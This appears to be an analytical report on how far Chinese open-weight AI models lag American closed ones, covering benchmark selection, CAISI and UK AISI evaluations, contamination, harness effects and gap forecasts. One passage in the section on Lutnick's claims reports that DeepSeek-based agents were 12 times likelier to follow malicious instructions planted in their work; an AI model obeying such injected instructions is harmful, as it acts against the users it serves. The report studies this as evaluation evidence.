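Moonshot's launch table for Kimi K3 has 35 rows: eight for coding, 12 for agent work, 12 for vision and only three for reasoning and knowledge. scaling01 points out that the table has no hacking, biology, chemistry or long-document tests, and little serious mathematics. Outside testers soon found K3 far behind in two of these subjects, exploit development and research mathematics.

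K3's record in the 35 rows was as follows.

| Rival | K3 ahead | Level | K3 behind | No score for rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 1 | 22 | 0 |

The 12 vision tests helped K3 against Opus 4.8, which it beat on all of them, but not against the two leaders. Without those tests, K3's share of wins would rise from 56% to 59% against Sol and from 34% to 39% against Fable 5. Moonshot flattered K3 more by leaving out FrontierMath and ExploitBench, where K3 trailed the leaders by more than 40 percentage points on each. Even if Moonshot had included them, a count of wins would largely hide those gaps, because two more losses to Fable 5 would only change K3's record from 12 wins in 35 to 12 in 37.

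Moonshot wrote three of the tests, and K3 came second on all three, which is some evidence that the company didn't design them to make K3 win. Moonshot also said in its launch post that K3 trails Fable 5 and Sol overall. K3 came first in about seven of the table's 35 rows, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*, so a reader of the whole table would not have concluded that K3 was the best model.

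Moonshot's later model card covers 45 tests, up from 30 at launch (five of which filled two rows each). The additions include AA-LCR, which tests work with long documents, and CritPt, which tests physics. K3 beat all five rivals on AA-LCR, but scored 23.4% on CritPt, where Sol scored 32.3%. The card still has no FrontierMath, no ARC-AGI and no benchmark devoted to hacking, although one of Moonshot's coding tests contains some security tasks.

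American companies, like Chinese ones, report results selectively. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* describes stressing the comparisons that the new model wins as typical of model releases. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a score only on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so scaling01 had to estimate where the model stood on the public one. OpenAI's Terminal-Bench scores for GPT-5.5 and Sol come from Codex, its own harness. Meta went further than either by using a specially customised Llama 4 in Arena. These cases don't show which country's companies report more selectively.

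### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. It used nine benchmarks in five domains, from a list it had fixed before seeing the results. The table also shows whether outsiders can see the tasks and whether DeepSeek had reported results on the same test.

| Benchmark | Tasks public? | On DeepSeek's list? | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
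|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | No | 71% | 32% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | Yes | 81% | 73% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (translating programs) | No | No | 78% | 41% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Yes | No | 79% | 74% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | Yes | 96% | 87% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly not | No | 79% | – | 63% | 46% |
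| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | No | 100% | 90% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | No | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | No | 99% | 92% | 94% | 96% |
| Overall rating | | | 1,260 | 749 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI built PortBench itself. A model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 hacking challenges from an Arizona State University training site. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks are "semi-private", meaning a few outside organisations may have seen them.

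Almost all of V4 Pro's deficit comes from these three tests. It trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of 35 points on them and four points on the other six. It trailed Opus 4.6 by about 16 points on the three but was slightly ahead on the rest. If CAISI had left out these three tests and weighted the remaining domains equally, V4 Pro would have been within a point of Opus 4.6.

Saturation explains some of the small gaps, especially in mathematics, where all the models score at least 90%. But V4 Pro is also close to Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience, where no model exceeds 81%, so it does seem to be nearer to the leaders in some kinds of work than in others.

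DeepSeek's choice of tests doesn't fully explain the pattern either. Only two of CAISI's nine tests were on DeepSeek's list, and V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the other seven, all in science and mathematics. CAISI charted DeepSeek's chosen tests separately from its own, but the chart of its own tests shows only those on which V4 Pro lagged. This makes the contrast look sharper than it does in the full table.

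#### What DeepSeek itself said

According to CAISI, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both roughly two months old at the time, on DeepSeek's data, but level with GPT-5, which was eight months old, on CAISI's tests. DeepSeek's own account was more modest than CAISI's reading of its data. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 in eight of the 21 rows with scores for both, and it beats GPT-5.4 in six of 17 and ties one. DeepSeek wrote that the model's reasoning trailed the state of the art by about three to six months and that, in internal tests of agent work, the model approached Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

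The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reads DeepSeek's report as placing V4 level with models about half a year old. On that reading, DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed by two to five months, not six. The two-month figure describes how close the scores in DeepSeek's table are, not what DeepSeek concluded from them.

### The gap on private and public tests

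CAISI's nine tests are too few to show whether open-weight models generally do worse on private tasks. A larger comparison from spring 2026 used eight private benchmarks and nine public ones. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the gap at each threshold as the time between the releases of the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

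In about 110 such measurements, open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Both gaps were smallest around the release of R1 and have grown since. The trend is more believable because it appears in two separate sets of tests, but that agreement doesn't explain why the gap is nearly twice as large on private benchmarks.

The public and private sets differ in content as well as in who can see the tasks. The public set is mostly school and graduate exam questions, with some programming. The private set has abstract puzzles, research mathematics, unusual machine-learning problems, long stories and METR's long tasks. All three benchmarks classed as "reasoning" are private, so their larger gap could come from the subject or from the secrecy. A cleaner experiment would be to write one set of questions, publish a random half, wait for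 new models and compare their scores on the two halves.

The data have other weaknesses, which don't all push the same way:

- Developers supplied about 70% of the scores for GSM8K, an old test of school mathematics, and most of those for MMLU, and selective reporting could make any of their models look better.
- OpenAI had access to many FrontierMath problems, and ARC-AGI questions have passed through companies' services, which could make closed models look too strong on the private side.
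- The first model to pass a threshold is often one that had a lucky run, and testers usually run more closed models, so closed models have more chances to be lucky.
- A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, decided which measurements to keep, and people overruled it only to let more in.

These problems probably don't explain the whole difference between four to six months and eight to ten months, but they make the extra four months an unreliable measure of cheating.

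### Did the models see the questions?

Contamination is the simplest explanation for a high public score. If a model has memorised a share m of the answers and would otherwise solve a share s of the tasks, its score is

score = m + (1 − m)s

A model that would otherwise solve 60% of a test's questions but has memorised a fifth of the answers scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%. To hide a gap as large as the one on PortBench, where V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%, the weaker model would need to have memorised 29% of the answers and the stronger one none. Contamination on that scale is possible for an old test whose solutions are widely available online, but a few leaked questions would not be enough.

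Outsiders can rarely check what a model was trained on. NVIDIA (2026), which hosts Kimi K3, lists the size, collection and labelling of that model's training data as undisclosed. Publishing a model's weights lets people run it but doesn't reveal the data used to train it.

Performance on new questions is an indirect check for memorization. V4 Pro's strong mathematics results in CAISI's table come from public contests held in 2024 and 2025, which it could have seen during training. But *DeepSeek-V4* also reports 95.2% on a contest from February 2026, about two months before the model's release, compared with 96.2% for Opus 4.6 and 97.7% for GPT-5.4. DeepSeek ran this test itself, and the contest may still have reached late training data, but the result makes it less likely that V4 Pro's mathematical ability is mostly memorization.

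Private tests are more private for some models than for others. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the centre queries OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, but downloads Chinese open-weight models and runs them on its own servers. The cloud services therefore receive the test questions, while Z.ai and DeepSeek never do. Nothing suggests that anyone has trained on PortBench, but a leak through those services would favour the closed models.

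### Training for the test without seeing it

A developer can raise a model's test score without seeing the answers by training the model on similar tasks. Lambert describes a market in training environments, which are simulated workplaces or coding problems with automatic grading. Leading American companies pay very large sums for new environments, and the companies following them, which are often Chinese, later buy the same ones at a steep discount. Lambert expects Chinese developers to keep up wherever someone can build an environment that resembles a test in the Artificial Analysis index. They would find it harder where no such environment is for sale.

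Training for well-known tests would produce small gaps on those tests and large ones on unusual tests, even if nobody had seen the questions. Lambert says open-weight models are far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, but unexpectedly strong on many other tests that nobody would have trained for. The resulting scores mislead customers only if the training doesn't carry over to the customers' own work.

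Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, sees some "brittleness" in K3, which suggests to him that Moonshot tuned it for benchmarks in a way that somewhat weakened its general ability. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, and he gives no example. But Moonshot itself concedes that K3 is noticeably behind both Fable 5 and Sol in user experience, a gap readers wouldn't expect from its benchmark table alone.

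American models show a similar split between public and private tests. In CAISI's July results, Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 87% to 81% on the public SWE-Bench Verified but lost 61% to 78% on the private PortBench. Opus 4.8 also scored eight points higher than Opus 4.6 on the public test but barely higher on the private one. Anthropic may have trained its models more for tasks like those in SWE-Bench, or translating programs, as in PortBench, may need different skills from repairing them.

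### Are the skills different?

Two of K3's results help distinguish the effect of a test being private from the effect of its subject. K3 took first place on AutomationBench-AA, which is private, but UK AISI and CAISI found it far behind the leading American models on ExploitBench, which is public. If K3's success depended on having seen the questions, it should have done better on the public test than on the private one.

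K3 also came first on the public part of AutomationBench, scoring 30.8% to Sol's 29.7% in Moonshot's own test, so an outsider's private version confirmed a result that the developer had chosen to publish. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, even though that benchmark is public. All of these results are consistent with developers emphasizing some subjects over others, but contamination could explain only some of them.

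The two explanations are hard to separate fully because developers train most for the subjects that popular public tests cover. Models then look weak in unpopular subjects whether or not the tests are secret. The distinction may not matter much to a buyer, because a model that is weak at hacking tasks for lack of training will still do them badly.

### Harnesses, budgets and hosting

The way testers run models can also change the gap between them. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, *DeepSeek-V4* reports 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6. CAISI measured 74% and 79%, which widened the gap from 0.2 points to five. DeepSeek used its own harness, with up to 500 steps and room for 512,000 tokens. CAISI gave every model the same plain harness and a budget of 500,000 tokens, weighted by type. CAISI says such differences tend to make its scores on this test lower than other testers' scores.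 Chance may account for a few points of the change.

The clearest evidence on harnesses comes from *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on recent Japanese financial certification exams. It ran the same models in two independent harnesses and, where possible, in their developers' own harnesses.

| Model | Terminus-2 | mini-SWE-agent | Maker's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.3 | 96.8 | 97.0 |
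| Claude Fable 5 | 96.4 | 96.3 | 91.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 92.1 | 84.9 | 92.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 86.1 | 90.1 | 91.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.4 | 74.7 | 43.9 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro scores about the same as Fable 5 when each runs in its maker's harness, but 11 points lower when both run in mini-SWE-agent, where it also scores below the older K3. GPT-6 Astra's score hardly changes between harnesses, while K2.6's varies by 31 points and is lowest in Moonshot's own product. Using one harness for all models therefore treats them equally only in a narrow sense, because some models cope with an unfamiliar harness much better than others. Customers who want to choose their own tools would consider that adaptability a strength.

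One reason Moonshot gives for K3's sensitivity to the harness is that it trained the model to work with a full record of its earlier reasoning. It warns that the output can become highly unstable if a harness doesn't pass this record back. The company's own table mixes three harnesses, but the choice of harness made little difference where the company reported K3's results in two of them. On DeepSWE, a coding test, K3 scored 67.5% in Kimi Code and 67.3% in mini-SWE-agent.

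Even the prompt can change a model's score. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics problems, it used an answer format recommended by Z.ai and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. That difference is as large as any of the mathematics gaps between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6.

Safety filters can make a model look weaker than it is. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long coding jobs, K3 beat Fable 5 by 42% to 35%. According to Moonshot's model card, Fable 5's filter passed work to Opus 4.8 on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score. But Opus 4.8 scored 40% on the whole test by itself, so the switch to a weaker model can't fully explain Fable 5's score unless changing models mid-job also lowers performance.

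#### Who runs the model

Anyone can host an open-weight model, and some hosts introduce errors or shortcuts that make it slightly worse. *BixBench3* (2026), a test of computational biology, ran the American models on their developers' own services but used five outside companies to run GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. People who run private tests often avoid Chinese developers' services to keep the questions secret. So if outside hosting lowers scores, it will lower them mainly on private tests, and this would explain part of the larger gap between American and Chinese models on those tests.

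CAISI avoided this problem with V4 Pro by running the model on its own hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It reproduced DeepSeek's score of about 90% on GPQA Diamond, which is good evidence that it had set the model up correctly. But GPQA is a multiple-choice test, so this result doesn't show whether the agent harness suited the model. An unsuitable harness could have lowered V4 Pro's results on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. It is much less likely to explain the 17-point gap on ARC-AGI-2, which isn't among the tests for which CAISI lists an agent budget.

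The token budget seems to matter less, at least for hacking. UK AISI first gave models 2.5 million tokens per attempt on 70 short security tasks, then 50 million on a larger set of 96. The open-weight models matched the same closed models both times.

### Can an interested government be the judge?

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. When it announced an earlier DeepSeek evaluation, it noted that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". The article also objects that CAISI shows a widening gap between the US and China, while the Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly steady one.

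Some of CAISI's findings went against American interests. It reported that V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in all three mathematics tests and cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. The index is independent of both governments, but it isn't a neutral check here, because in June only 20% of its weight came from tests with private tasks or hidden answers. If public tests overstate Chinese models' abilities, the index would have shared much of the error.

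UK AISI, a second government body, tested V4 Pro on its own tasks, which provides a partial check on CAISI's results. On its short security tasks, V4 Pro performed like Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best at hacking even when new. The check is only partial because Britain is an American ally and works with CAISI, and because the results cover only one of CAISI's five domains. But they also indicate that V4 Pro was more than two months behind, and that the gap was larger on long tasks.

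The objection that outsiders can't inspect the tests applies mainly to PortBench. If each domain counts equally, leaving out PortBench would reduce Opus 4.6's average lead over V4 Pro only slightly, from 7.7 points to 6.6. Other testers can repeat the remaining comparisons, because the ARC Prize Foundation owns the ARC-AGI-2 tasks and CTF-Archive-Diamond is public. The hacking comparison does need repeating, because CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from only part of the test.

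CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before testing V4 Pro, but the list changes between reports. The main results in CAISI's July assessment add ExploitBench and omit ARC-AGI-2, the test on which V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by the most. CAISI has promised a detailed description of PortBench. It could also let another institute run the test, or publish tasks it has replaced. Outsiders could then judge whether the tasks were fair without developers getting the answers to the current ones.

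## How does a gap in scores become a number of months?

To say that a model is "four months behind", an analyst finds the date on which the leading models first reached its score and counts the time from then until the model's release. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* does this for open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June 2026, scored about the same as GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released on 5 March. The difference is 103 days, or 3.4 months.

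Months are easier to grasp than index points, but the number of months still depends on the index. By yaroslavvb's count, DeepSeek V4 Pro was only 2.2 months behind when it came out in April, because it matched Claude Sonnet 4.6. In September, Epoch AI gave V4 Pro 149.2 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The first American model to score higher was GPT-5, released 8.5 months before V4 Pro. CAISI's estimate of eight months is close to the ECI figure.

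### Looking back and looking ahead

The count just described gives the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leaders reached the follower's current level. This gap is known once the scores are settled. The forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leaders' current level.

If both sides improve at steady rates, the two gaps follow from the difference in points:

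backward-looking gap = difference in points / leaders' points per year

forward-looking gap = difference in points / follower's points per year

Suppose the follower is 6 points behind, the leaders gain 12 points a year and the follower gains 18. The leaders were at the follower's level six months ago, and the follower will reach the leaders' present level in four months. Because the leaders will keep improving, the follower closes the gap by only 6 points a year and will take a year to catch up. If the follower gained 12 points a year or fewer, it would never catch up, although it would keep passing the leaders' old scores.

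### Kimi K3's lag on two indexes

In July 2026, scaling01, an independent commentator, calculated Kimi K3's lag on both the Artificial Analysis index and the ECI. K3 scored 57 on the first. No leading model had scored exactly 57, but Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 56 and Claude Fable 5 had scored 60. Opus 4.8 came out 49 days before K3 and Fable 5 came out 37 days before, so K3's lag was between 1.2 and 1.6 months.

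In the nearest-model method, the leading model that scores just above the follower gives the shortest possible gap, and the one just below gives the longest. To get a single figure, an analyst can assume steady progress between the two releases. K3's score was a quarter of the way from 56 to 60, the scores of two Claude models released 12 days apart. The leaders would therefore have reached K3's level three days after the first Claude release and 46 days, or 1.5 months, before K3's.

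scaling01's preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for K3 fell between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex from 5 February and GPT-5.4 Pro from 5 March, so the gap was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. The single figure was 5.3 months because K3's score was very close to that of GPT-5.3 Codex.

The other method fits a smooth trend line to each country's best models over time, then measures the horizontal distance between the lines. This gave longer gaps on both indexes.

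| Measure | Artificial Analysis index | ECI, preliminary |
|---|---|---|
| From the model just above K3 | 1.2 months | 4.4 months |
| From the model just below K3 | 1.6 months | 5.3 months |
| Single figure between the two | 1.5 months | 5.3 months |
| Between the trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| Forecast from the trend lines | Chinese models lead in late 2027 | Chinese models don't catch up |

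scaling01 prefers trend lines because they depend less on which models happened to come out just before K3, and because they show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Their weakness is that they smooth over sudden jumps. If K3 marks a lasting acceleration in China, the trend lines overstate the gap. If K3 is an unusually good model, the nearest-model figures understate how far behind Chinese developers normally are. One release can't settle which is true.

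Changing the index adds more than three months to the gap, while changing the method adds about a month or a month and a half. K3 was good at the agent and coding tasks that made up most of the Artificial Analysis index at the time, but weak on FrontierMath, which counted towards the preliminary ECI score.

#### How well did the estimate hold up?

Epoch AI later gave K3 an official score of 157.3, nearly two points above scaling01's estimate. The scores of the two OpenAI models had also changed, to 156.2 and 158.6, so K3 was still between them and the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months still holds. K3 is now about halfway between the two, which lowers the point estimate to 4.9 months. Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier passed 157.3 around 10 February, which gives a gap of 5.1 months.

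The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months reflects only the four weeks between two OpenAI releases. It isn't a margin of error, because it ignores the uncertainty in K3's score, which has a 90% interval of 154.7 to 159.7. If the true score were at the bottom of that interval, the first leader to reach it would be GPT-5.2 Pro, 7.1 months before K3. If it were at the top, the first would be GPT-5.5 Pro, 2.8 months before K3. This rough check treats the leaders' scores as exact, but it suggests that "three to seven months" is a better summary than "4.4 to 5.3".

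Small changes in score can matter just as much on the Artificial Analysis index. GPT-5.5 scored 55 on the version in use that summer and was 12 weeks older than K3. If K3 had scored 55 instead of 57, its lag would have been about 2.8 months, nearly double the published figure.

### Why did the trend lines give opposite forecasts?

On the Artificial Analysis index, the Chinese trend was rising faster than the American one. scaling01 projected that the two would cross in late 2027 and that Moonshot would pass Anthropic as early as February. On the ECI, the trend lines never crossed.

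Forecasts of when a follower will catch up are fragile because they depend on the difference between two nearly equal rates. Suppose the follower is 5 points behind and the leaders gain 14 points a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the frontier since late 2024. A follower that gains 16 points a year will catch up in two and a half years. At 15 points a year it will take five years, and at 14 it will never catch up. On the ECI, scaling01 estimated yearly gains of 16.2 points for Z.ai, 14.3 for OpenAI and 13.8 for Moonshot. At those rates Z.ai would eventually overtake OpenAI and Moonshot would not, but each rate comes from a handful of releases.

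Forecasting from a trend on a weighted index also requires the index to keep measuring the same thing. Three months after the forecast, the move to version 5.0 widened the best open-weight model's deficit from 3 points to 12. Nobody could have foreseen that change by extending the July curves.

Doubleword's *Prediction* forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. Yet when Doubleword repeated its analysis on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis, the average lag had barely changed, staying at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but most of the other lags had grown moderately. A day after the predicted date, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still put one of the strongest open-weight models 11 to 12 points behind the leaders.

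Mozilla, the maker of Firefox and an advocate for open models, has fitted trends to METR's time horizons, and the results imply another crossing. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the fit puts open-weight models 4.4 months behind closed ones. Their time horizon doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At the closed models' pace, 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling. Open-weight models would cover that in about three months if closed models stopped improving, but would need nearly 11 months to catch up if closed models kept improving. METR's estimates for the best models are very uncertain, however, and a modest error in either doubling time would move the crossing by many months.

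### Which leaders count?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations. scaling01 estimated its ECI score at 161, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166. Mythos Preview is much stronger than K3, but including it doesn't change K3's backward-looking gap on the ECI, because other American models had already passed K3's level in February or March.

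The forward-looking gap does change, because Mythos Preview sets a higher target. scaling01 projected that the Chinese trend would reach that target, a score of 161, on 7 March 2027, or between late December and mid-June allowing for uncertainty in the trend. Moonshot's own trend would reach it on 23 December 2026.

Converting that date into a gap requires a starting point. scaling01 counts from the announcement of Mythos Preview, which gives 11 months. Other starting points are also defensible:

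- Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, and counting from then gives more than 12 months.
- Someone who counts only public releases would start with Fable 5 on 9 June and get less than nine months, since Fable 5's score at the time was also a point lower.
- Counting from K3's launch on 16 July gives 7.7 months, which is the answer to how long China would need from that day.

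All of these describe nearly the same forecast, so a forward-looking gap means little without a stated target and starting date. Including Mythos Preview in the trend also raises Anthropic's rate of progress on the ECI from 18.1 to 25 points a year.

The list of eligible leaders can occasionally change the backward-looking gap too. In mid-June, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5 first but noted that it was unavailable at the time, which left Opus 4.8 as the best model people could use. Without Fable 5 in the July calculation, the first leader above K3's 57 points is GPT-5.6 Sol, which was only a week old. The gap then ranges from 0.2 to 1.6 months, and at the lower end K3 looks almost level with the frontier.

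Models that companies keep entirely private are harder to account for. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models because of legal uncertainty about the models' hacking and weapons-related abilities. If either company had a model 5 points above the best public one, a follower gaining 14 points a year would need about four more months to match it. scaling01 also argues that American companies test their models for safety more thoroughly before release than Chinese ones, which could hide another month of their lead. Both adjustments are plausible, but nobody outside the companies can check their size. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, so adding a hidden lead only for American companies would bias the comparison.

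### When is an open-weight model level with a closed one?

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones in the first five months of 2026. The average difference was 8 points on the ECI, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was a lag of three months and about 7 points.

Epoch AI measured the lag on every day of the period, not just when a new model came out. This matters because the lag grows until a better open-weight model appears. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, it was five months behind Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model with a higher score, which came out on 18 November. No better open-weight model had appeared by 28 May, so the lag had grown to 6.3 months. A chart that shows only release days, such as yaroslavvb's, shows each lag at its smallest.

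K2.6's figures are longer than the four-month average partly because they compare scores directly. Epoch AI's main estimate uses a more lenient test. Epoch recalculates the whole index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The four-month figure therefore means that four months earlier, the best closed model wasn't clearly better than the best open-weight model is now. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the lag rises to six months. Dividing the 8-point difference by the frontier's gain of 14 points a year gives almost seven months.

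The lenient rule is sensible for deciding whether a lead is larger than the noise, but most readers will take "four months behind" to mean that the leaders had the same ability four months ago. Six months is the better estimate of that lag. It also matches the gap of about six months that *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) described as holding steady in February.

Other studies assign the lag differently. *How far behind are open models*, which compares public and private tests, assigns each gap to the open-weight model that closes it. Kimi K2.5 therefore has a ten-month lag at one threshold, even though it was closer to the frontier overall.

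### Kimi K3.1 Pro: 93 days or 12 points?

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. EconoTimes reported that the model had reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days on one index, but was 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on another. The 93 days come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. The 12 points come from version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index, where K3.1 Pro scored 46 at launch and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, according to IT之家.

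The 12 points can't easily be turned into months, because measuring a gap back in time requires scores for old leaders as well as new ones. Globaia, which charts the AI race since 2023, switched to the ECI because, it says, version 5 re-scored only the newest models. The Progress Index, whose design follows the ECI, meets the same need for Artificial Analysis.

EconoTimes doesn't name the American model that K3.1 Pro matched. Claude Opus 5 is the most likely candidate, since Anthropic released it on 24 July, 91 days before K3.1 Pro. The same article puts Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind Fable 5, but their release dates are 175 days apart, so the index may use slightly different dates.

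K3.1 Pro can be both three months and 12 points behind if the leading models improved quickly between July and October. The two indexes also use different sets of results, and K3.1 Pro may do relatively better on the tests behind the Progress Index. The published figures don't show how much each explanation contributes.

A new leader affects the score gap and the number of months differently. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Intelligence Index in late October, when only selected users had access to it. With Carbon included, K3.1 Pro was already more than 12 points behind. If K3.1 Pro's score hasn't changed, Claude Fable 5.2's score of 65 in November widened the gap to 18 or 19 points. The gap of 11 to 12 points that EconoTimes gave on 4 December therefore fits October's leader better than December's.

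The 93-day lag doesn't change when stronger models appear, because it describes K3.1 Pro on the day of its release. Moonshot didn't post the weights until 4 November, so the lag was 105 days for people who wanted to run the model themselves. By 4 December, the level that K3.1 Pro had matched was 135 days old, or about 4.4 months.

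## Which tests stand behind claims that China or others have caught up?

Public claims about the AI race usually rest on one or two tests, and people who disagree often rely on different ones. In July 2026, those who thought China had caught up cited web-design votes and the Artificial Analysis index, while the US Commerce Secretary cited hacking tests. Both sides used accurate figures, but some of the conclusions were much broader than those figures supported.

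### "American AI dominates", September 2025

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, concluded that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

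How far Chinese models trail depends on the subject. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved in CAISI's later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released that November.

| Test | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
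| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

DeepSeek V3.1 trailed GPT-5 by more than 33 points on Cybench but by less than one on MMLU-Pro, and it beat Opus 4 in science and on both mathematics tests. "Dominates" fits the hacking results but is too strong for the rest. The near-tie on MMLU-Pro is weak evidence that the two models are equally capable, because all five models scored between 85% and 91%.

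Lutnick also called it dangerous to rely on foreign AI. CAISI's security tests are the relevant evidence for that claim. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than agents running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. This matters to customers, but it doesn't show how close DeepSeek was to the frontier.

Kimi K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5, which was three months older, on seven of the eight tests, but it beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on seven of the eight. The same table can therefore be used to argue that China is behind overall or that it leads in open-weight models.

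### Stanford's 2.7%

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the performance gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% as of March. The figure comes from Arena's text leaderboard, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7% of the lower score.

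A percentage of an Elo-style rating has no fixed meaning, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena had set all its ratings 1,000 points lower, the two models would have had 503 and 464 points, and the same 39-point gap would have been 8.4%, even though voters had behaved the same way. Converting the gap into a win rate avoids this problem. A 39-point lead means that voters should prefer Opus 4.6 about 56% of the time.

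The best American model's small lead on Arena supports the claim that ordinary users would find the best Chinese model nearly as pleasing. It is much weaker evidence that the two are close on difficult work. In the same spring, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind on tests with definite answers. Stanford HAI warns, directly below the Arena figure, that a model may rank high partly because it has been adapted to the site.

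Arena's gap has also changed very little, while other measures have changed a lot. By 22 November, Kimi K3 was the highest-ranked Chinese model on the text board, with 1,488 points to the leader's 1,527, again a gap of 39 points. The gap reflected neither the excitement about K3 in July nor the worry in the autumn that Chinese models were falling behind.

### GLM-5.2 and the missing puzzles

In July 2026, CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That six-month lag is two months shorter than V4 Pro's was in the spring.

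However, the two Chinese models scored within about two points of each other on all seven of the CAISI software, science and mathematics tests that both took, and each scored higher on some. GLM-5.2 was clearly better only at hacking, where it scored 39% on CTF-Archive-Diamond and V4 Pro scored an estimated 32%.

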